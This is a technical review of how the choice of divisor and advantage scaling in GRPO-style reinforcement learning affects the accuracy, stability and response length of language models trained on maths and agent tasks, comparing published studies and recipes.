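Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of this weighting on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update strength with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap is narrower because small groups often contain only correct or only incorrect answers, which leaves no disagreement for the division to amplify. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The difficulty bias is therefore real,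 but much smaller at a common group size than in the large-group limit.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all $G$ responses are correct or all are wrong, $\sigma$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. For about 11% of the problems, Llama succeeded in all 64 attempts or in none, so at these recorded success rates they would never produce a mixed group.

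DAPO discards exactly these groups. This doesn't change the direction of the remaining groups' gradients, and DAPO still divides their advantages by $\sigma$. More of each batch contributes to the gradient, but DAPO has to sample more responses. With a batch-wide token mean, discarding these groups also keeps their tokens out of the divisor, where they would reduce the weight of every other token.

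Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 artificial questions, each with one adjustable parameter of its own. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each step at least twice as large at the same learning rate, so part of this gap may reflect faster training. DAPO improved fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because the questions shared no parameters, the simulation could not show whether extra weight on hard questions slows learning on the others.

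### The case for keeping the division

Defenders of the division say it sets a suitable step size for each question. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, study how sharply the success rate curves as the model's parameters change. Where it curves sharply, a large step can overshoot, so the usual rule is to take steps inversely proportional to the curvature. Under their simplifying assumptions, the curvature near the current parameters is at most proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore allows larger steps on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

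Their proof gives the scaled update a better convergence guarantee if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, stays below 0.4. It assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question and no interference between questions. The last assumption roughly held at the start of their training runs but not at the end.

Experiments give more direct evidence. Ge and colleagues compared scaling by the group's standard deviation, scaling by the batch's standard deviation, and no scaling, using the same baseline and optimiser. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, training accuracy after 300 steps was about 3 points higher with group scaling than with no scaling on the easier questions, and about 7 points higher on the harder ones. Group scaling also beat batch scaling. Its lead narrowed later but did not disappear. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already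 solve most of its training questions, the final differences between the three methods were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Group scaling seems to help mainly while a model still has many unsolved questions of different difficulty.

A developer can also keep the adjusted step size without optimising the arcsine objective. Ge and colleagues' variant, IS-GRPO, samples questions in proportion to their estimated standard deviation. A hard question is then sampled less often but weighted more heavily each time. In theory the two effects cancel, so the expected update optimises the plain success rate. IS-GRPO kept a small lead in the 7-billion-parameter test, where the other rules were indistinguishable.

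The argument for group scaling is weaker when rewards are noisy. Two responses with reward-model scores of 0.70 and 0.71 get scaled advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a wrong and a correct answer would get, even if the difference is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a reward model, dropping the division improved win rates and the variety of answers, but that it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

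When outcomes are random, dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) links to overconfidence. Suppose a model must predict the probability of an event that happens 70% of the time, and its rewards favour higher predictions when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't. If the division makes upward and downward updates equally strong, the prediction keeps rising past 70% because upward updates are more frequent. Without the division, a suitable scoring rule makes the rarer downward updates stronger, so the two balance at 70%.

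Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division and none did without it. Accuracy was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without. Scaling each reward separately before combining them worked best, with 81% correct format and 32.8% accuracy.

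### Scaling over the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Its version for reasoning with tools subtracts each group's mean reward, then divides all the advantages by the same number. This keeps the size of updates steady as rewards change but leaves the relative weights of the questions as they are in Dr. GRPO.

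Hu and colleagues object that a group of four or eight gives a poor estimate of the spread, and that the estimate depends on the same rewards it scales. They also warn that the advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. However, no reward in a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the group's mean, so no scaled advantage in a group of eight exceeds 2.65 in size. Scaling does enlarge noise when scores are nearly equal, as with the scores of 0.70 and 0.71.

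In one experiment, models were trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on these but 0.0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per new problem, GRPO scored 0.4% and REINFORCE++ 40.0%. But the basic version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch's mean reward instead of the group's, so the difference may come from the baseline. In the test with tools, the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts group means averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%, but the two also used different KL penalties.

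Hu and colleagues cite two studies that compared the scaling rules. ScaleRL, which used 16,000 hours of processor time, found batch scaling slightly better in efficiency and final performance, and LitePPO's ablations also favoured it. Ge and colleagues found the opposite for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The better choice probably depends on the model and on how much the difficulty of its remaining questions varies.

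### Errors in small groups before any scaling

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that small groups give biased advantage estimates on hard and easy questions even without the division. Suppose the true success rate on a question is 5%. A correct response should then have an advantage of 0.95. But a group of eight that contains both correct and wrong responses has a mean of at least 12.5%, so the advantage is at most 0.875. On easy questions, the same effect makes the penalty for a wrong response too small. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

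The result applies only to groups with mixed rewards, as Yang and colleagues state. Over all groups, including those with identical rewards, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. Much of the shortfall comes from including a response's own reward in that mean. On average, this shrinks the advantages by the same factor for every question, so it favours no question over another.

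Their correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. It gives more weight to correct answers on questions that look harder than this estimate implies, and to wrong answers on questions that look easier. It gives less weight to the rest. Adding HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on three models raised average maths accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points. In one test that grouped problems by difficulty, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on hard problems and changed little on easier ones. The improvement suggests that extra weight on rare successes can be useful, but it does not show that the statistical error caused the original weakness, because HA-DW would change the weights even if the group means were exact.

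### How the scaling can affect length

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage within a group by the same positive number, so it cannot create a preference for long or short responses, but it can strengthen one that comes from elsewhere. Hard questions tend to draw long and mostly wrong responses, and dividing by response length penalises each token of a long wrong response less. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these questions more weight, which strengthens any push towards longer answers. It also gives more weight to very easy questions, which often draw short correct responses, so the net effect on length depends on the mix of questions.

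The effect is clearest when the reward itself contains a length penalty. Suppose all responses to a question are correct and the penalty spreads their rewards evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has a scaled advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, has cancelled out, so in such a group a small $\alpha$ pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) gives this derivation and reports that response length and accuracy both fell sharply with the division, so its training method omits that step.

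*APR* (2026) describes the same problem and uses DAPO to discard groups in which every answer is correct. This avoids the runaway penalty but gives up the chance to shorten answers to questions the model always solves. *DLER* (2025) combines batch scaling with a simple length limit, a higher upper clipping limit and DAPO's way of selecting groups. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the combination reduced token use and recovered the accuracy that batch scaling alone had lost.

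Very few experiments separate the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation from the effect of dividing by response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues change both at once in their comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) first replaced the response's length with a constant, then also dropped the standard deviation. Hou trained OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K for 80 steps with two random seeds. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO, a difference about as large as the one between seeds. Hou reports accuracy for these variants but not response length.

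*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, provides the closest test of whether this scaling affects length. It compared scaling by the group's standard deviation, scaling by the mini-batch's, and no scaling, and found no significant effect on benchmark results or growth in response length. This suggests that scaling alone has little effect on length. However, Magistral's objective averages over all tokens in a group, so the comparison cannot show whether scaling strengthens the incentive created by dividing by each response's own length.

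## Which divisor does best in controlled comparisons, and which are in use

Experiments that change only the divisor give conflicting results about which one produces the most accurate model. The divisor can affect a model's final accuracy, how quickly it gets there, the length of its responses and the stability of training. Most comparisons report only some of these effects.

### Base models and models already trained to reason

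*Part I* compared the per-response mean with the token mean on two versions of Qwen3-8B, a base version that had only been pretrained and an aligned version already trained to reason and follow instructions. Each training set contained 5,000 maths problems, from easy to hard. The model wrote eight responses per question, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and the researchers tested it on six maths benchmarks.

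On the base model, the token mean learned faster, reached a higher peak and trained more reliably, especially on hard problems. On the aligned model, the per-response mean learned faster and reached higher final accuracy on most datasets. *Part I* therefore recommends the token mean for base models and the per-response mean for instruction-tuned models. It argues that an aligned model already reasons steadily, so giving all tokens equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful.

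The token limit might also explain the aligned model's results. That model wrote longer responses from the start, so more of them probably reached the limit. A response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, and the token mean gives it more weight than any shorter response in its group. In a separate experiment, leaving truncated responses out of the loss helped considerably at a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. At the lower limit, the reasoning in many of these responses was still making progress. If truncation explains the aligned model's results, the per-response mean should lose much of its lead at 20,000 tokens, but the study did not include that comparison.

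The evidence is a set of accuracy curves, with no table of final scores. The published configuration lists a single random seed, and the shaded bands show how much a smoothed curve fluctuates over time, not how much repeated runs differ. In the baseline experiments, training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about two points, which leaves little room for one divisor to beat another.

*Part I* also tested how to scale advantages. Dropping the division by the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where the rewards soon became almost identical. It made little difference on hard problems, where the rewards stayed varied.

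Lite PPO combines the token mean with batch scaling, which the study preferred to group scaling. It beat both GRPO and DAPO on base models. DAPO also uses the token mean, so the divisor cannot explain Lite PPO's lead over DAPO.

### The effect of the divisor in longer training runs

A short run can mistake faster learning for a better final result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two by fitting a curve to the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out maths problems:

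$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is computation in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$ GPU-hours. A larger $B$ means a steeper rise.

One experiment compared the per-response mean, a token mean over each question's group and a token mean over the whole batch. An 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example reasoning was trained on the Polaris maths problems. Each update used 16 responses to each of 48 questions, with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response. The group-wide token mean had the highest performance ceiling, as estimated from fitted curves, possibly because it weights every question equally.

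Khatri and colleagues combined the group-wide token mean with their other preferred choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. They tested each choice by reversing it and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching to the per-response mean changed the performance ceiling by no more than their error margin of 0.02, estimated from three identical ScaleRL runs. They conclude that the divisor mainly affects how efficiently the model learns.

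The longer test deserves more weight. The first comparison used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. With the values fitted to ScaleRL ($C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$), a run achieves about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. A ceiling estimated from the shorter runs is therefore partly an extrapolation. The baseline method also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses exceeded the limit.

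Differences in overall gradient size probably did not distort the comparison. Khatri and colleagues used AdamW with $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$, far below the usual $10^{-8}$, so the optimiser could cancel any common factor that a divisor introduced.

ScaleRL also limits response length, which may hide some of the divisor's effect. If the model is still reasoning at a randomly chosen point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the program inserts a sentence telling it that time is up and to give its final answer. Long wrong responses then cannot keep growing under any divisor. The result therefore applies to a stable recipe with controlled length. The 16,000-hour test did not include a constant divisor or the batch-wide token mean.

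### How much lengths vary within a question

The divisor mattered more for a base model whose responses varied widely in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared the per-response mean with the token mean on about 17,000 maths problems. Training was stable with both on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger model's answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training was unstable with the per-response mean.

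The researchers measured the coefficient of variation of response lengths during the first ten steps of training runs that used the token mean, before training had changed either model much.

| Model | All responses | Responses to the same question | Mean lengths of different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

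Average response length varied across questions by about the same amount for both models, but the base model's responses to the same question varied much more in length than the other model's. With such uneven lengths, the per-response mean gives each token in a short response far more weight than each token in a long one. The study attributes the instability to this difference in weight.

This result goes against the argument that the token mean is riskier when response lengths vary because a few long responses dominate the update. By Fan and colleagues' formula, a group of 16 equally informative responses would have an effective sample size under the token mean of about 7 for the base model and about 13 for the distilled model. Yet the base model trained stably with the token mean and not with the per-response mean. Effective sample size alone evidently does not predict stability, at least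 for maths problems with one response per attempt.

Length spread may not be the only cause. The study's preliminary runs on the base model had a limit of 8,000 tokens and used a less precise number format than the runs on the distilled model, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens.

In another experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, changing the number of updates per batch reversed the trend in response length, even though the divisor stayed the same. With 16 updates for each batch of 512 questions, responses became shorter during training and accuracy fell. With one update for each batch of 64 questions, responses kept growing and accuracy stayed stable.

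### Agents that act over several turns

*ARLArena* (Wang et al.) tested the two rules on agents with 4 billion parameters. The tasks were simulated household chores in text (ALFWorld), simulated online shopping (WebShop), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and maths with software tools. Training started from the base model for maths, and from a model that had already learned from its own successful attempts for the other three tasks.

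| Task | Token mean | Per-response mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME, best of four attempts | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, best of four attempts | 30.8% | 21.6% |

The token mean did better on every test except ALFWorld. *ARLArena* reports an average of 46.2 for the token mean and 39.2 for the alternative, but these averages mix success rates with task scores on other scales. The token mean also leads when only the success rates are averaged, by 56.9% to 48.4%.

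Wang and colleagues suggest that the per-response mean did badly in maths because response lengths varied most there. This fits the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but does not explain the loss of 15 points on Sokoban, where lengths varied less. The starting model does not explain the pattern either. The maths results are consistent with the advice in *Part I* to use the token mean on a base model, but the better rule differed among the other three tasks, even though all three started from a tuned model.

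The per-response mean in this experiment also differs from the one Fan and colleagues recommend for agents. *ARLArena* averages within each turn and then over all turns, so an attempt with 30 turns has ten times the weight of one with three. Fan and colleagues give every complete attempt equal weight, but *ARLArena* did not test that rule.

In *ARLArena*, replacing the token mean with the per-response mean lowered the average by 15%, although the paper's conclusion describes the divisor's effect as limited. By comparison, replacing GRPO's token ratios with GSPO's whole-response ratios raised the average by 13%. The table gives one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

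The version of GSPO in *ARLArena* also uses the token mean, so a token's weight does not depend on the length of its own response, as in LUSPO. The success of this version is therefore evidence for whole-response ratios and clipping, but not for averaging within each response.

### When longer responses help

A divisor that changes response length can raise accuracy for one model and lower it for another. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports on several models trained with different length penalties. Accuracy often rose with response length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% with the token mean and no length penalty, using more than 12,000 tokens per response. With a penalty that was stronger on questions the model usually solved, it scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens.

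These results are consistent with LUSPO's, in which longer responses came with higher accuracy. A rule that allows longer responses helps a model that stops too early, while a model that already writes too much benefits from a rule or penalty that restrains it. The best length also depends on the test. On the harder AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5% as responses grew, with no peak within the lengths tested.

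The study also found that as responses grew longer, the most frequent answer among many attempts at the same question was correct on more questions, but individual attempts differed from it more often. A developer who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore prefer longer reasoning than one who uses a single response. Which of two divisors does better could also depend on which of these methods is used to test them.

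GFPO generates a larger group of responses and trains only on those its filter selects. Researchers who tried to reproduce it kept the shortest eight of 16 responses, but their models' outputs became longer than with the unfiltered method. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong responses before training could make them less likely. If so, a rule that gives long wrong responses very little weight could also lengthen outputs, as critics of the per-response mean predict.

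Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence for that prediction in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, an updated version of *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*. They trained two distilled reasoning models with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In separate runs, they updated each model on all responses, only on wrong ones, or only on correct ones. They then tested the models with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The table gives the accuracy lost at the lower limit, in percentage points.

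| Training | AIME 2024, 1.5B model | AMC 2023, 1.5B model | AIME 2024, 7B model | AMC 2023, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| All responses | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong responses only | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct responses only | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Among the trained models, those trained only on wrong responses lost the most accuracy in all four tests, and those trained only on correct responses lost the least. This fits the predicted effect of GRPO's division by length. However, every trained model lost less accuracy than the original, so training on wrong responses apparently did not make outputs longer than before. Mu and colleagues take the differences as a sign that correct responses help a model adapt to the training conditions. Their check with Dr. GRPO supports their conclusions about accuracy, but the table does not isolate the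 divisor's effect on length.

### Why the comparisons disagree

*Part I* describes its result as a difference between base and aligned models, but differences in truncation and in how much response lengths vary could produce the same pattern. A base model may mix very short and very long responses, while a distilled reasoning model writes long responses more consistently. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to test base and aligned models at several token limits and report how much lengths vary within each question.

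Truncation can also make training unstable. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses exceeded the length limit. In their ScaleRL runs with the same model, fewer than 5% of responses exceeded it for more than 90% of training. Unless a comparison reports the share of truncated responses, readers cannot tell whether a rule improved reasoning or only reduced truncation.

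Scores on small tests are noisy. Each question on a 30-question AIME test is worth 3.3 points, and if a model has an even chance of solving each one, its score from a single attempt at the test has a standard error of about nine points. Averaging 64 attempts per question reduces the error from random sampling to about one point, but the result still depends on which 30 questions the test contains. Mu and colleagues found that scores fluctuate mainly because of questions that a model solves only some of the time, and they recommend averaging over several attempts. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when the test grew to 500.

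Repeated training runs are needed even when each model is tested many times, because two runs with the same divisor can generate different responses early on and then learn from different data. The three runs by Khatri and colleagues give a useful estimate of this variation for ScaleRL, but their margin of 0.02 may be too narrow for a less stable method, and it would be wrong to apply it to a different model or benchmark.

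Using the same learning rate for all divisors can also favour one of them. AdamW cancels a constant difference in gradient size, but a divisor's effect on gradient size may vary from batch to batch. A divisor that produces larger steps early in training could make the model learn faster or become unstable for this reason alone. *Part I* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and Khatri and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Neither describes tuning the rate separately for each divisor.

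### Choosing weights from the sampled lengths

Two proposed methods, ΔL Normalization and λ-GRPO, use weights that adapt to response length instead of a fixed rule. ΔL Normalization is designed to reduce the variance of the update without changing its expected direction.

The calculation behind such weights is standard in statistics. Let $g_i$ be the summed gradient of response $i$, including its advantage. Suppose that every $g_i$ has the same expected value and that its variance is proportional to the response's length $T_i$, because each token adds some noise. Among all weighted sums $\sum_i w_i g_i$ whose weights add up to 1, the one with the lowest variance uses

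$$w_i = \frac{1/T_i}{\sum_j 1/T_j}$$

A developer can also choose a compromise between these weights and equal ones:

$$w_i = \frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{-\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives every summed gradient the same weight, as a constant divisor does, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the lowest variance. For four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, $\alpha = 1$ gives weights of about 0.52, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.05, which almost halve the variance compared with equal weights.

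Within one group, however, the weights at $\alpha = 1$ equal those of GRPO's per-response mean up to a common factor. The lower variance therefore comes with the same length bias unless a response's length is unrelated to its expected gradient. The two are probably related in language models, because the gradient contains one term per token and wrong responses are often longer than correct ones. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but lowers the variance by less.

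λ-GRPO makes the preference for length a learned parameter, λ. In outline, a response of length $T_i$ gets a weight $f_\lambda(T_i)$, so training can move towards giving long responses more or less influence. The developer then doesn't have to decide in advance whether the per-response mean or the token mean suits the task.

But a learned preference is not necessarily a correct one. Suppose that λ follows the same objective as the model. Before the first update on a new group, the reward part of that objective is

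$$J = \sum_i f_\lambda(T_i)\,A_i$$

Changing λ can raise $J$ without improving any response, by moving weight towards lengths at which responses already have positive advantages. If correct responses are usually shorter, for example, λ would shift weight towards short responses. This may help if short responses suit the task, but it could also strengthen a temporary pattern from early in training. A useful test would compare the learned rule with the best fixed rule over several seeds and check whether accuracy on new questions rises along with the objective.

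### What published recipes use

Most of the recent recipes that Khatri and colleagues describe use some form of the token mean, but DeepSeek's GRPO recipe divides by each response's own length. The table lists these recipes and SAMPO, which Wang and colleagues built from the best choices in *ARLArena*.

| Recipe | Divisor | Another important choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRPO | Length of each response | Equal clipping limits on both sides |
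| DAPO | Tokens of the group | Higher upper clipping limit |
| Magistral | Tokens of the group | Continuous updates of the model that generates responses |
| MiniMax-M1 | Tokens of the group | More precise calculation in the output layer |
| ScaleRL | Tokens of the group | Forced end to long reasoning |
| SAMPO | Tokens of the batch | Whole-response ratios and clipping |

The table lists divisors as written in the formulas. DAPO's training program probably averages over more tokens than its formula does, judging by its settings in verl.

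The popularity of the token mean is weak evidence that it works better, because these recipes also share other parts. Magistral's recipe is close to DAPO's, for example, and ScaleRL combines ideas from several earlier ones. When Khatri and colleagues compared complete recipes, DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, while ScaleRL reached the highest fitted ceiling, 0.61. The recipes differed in their losses, clipping and training schedules as well as their divisors, so this result does not show that the per-response mean caused the instability.

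Other choices can matter more than the divisor. In an early version of their recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision. This reduced small differences between the token probabilities computed by the program that generated responses and the one that trained the model. A developer whose training is failing may gain more from checking for such a mismatch than from changing the divisor.

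According to Khatri and colleagues, the reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax-01 describe training choices but lack extensive experiments showing why those choices are better than the alternatives. OpenAI did not release details of how it trained its o1 reasoning models, so outsiders cannot tell which divisor it used.
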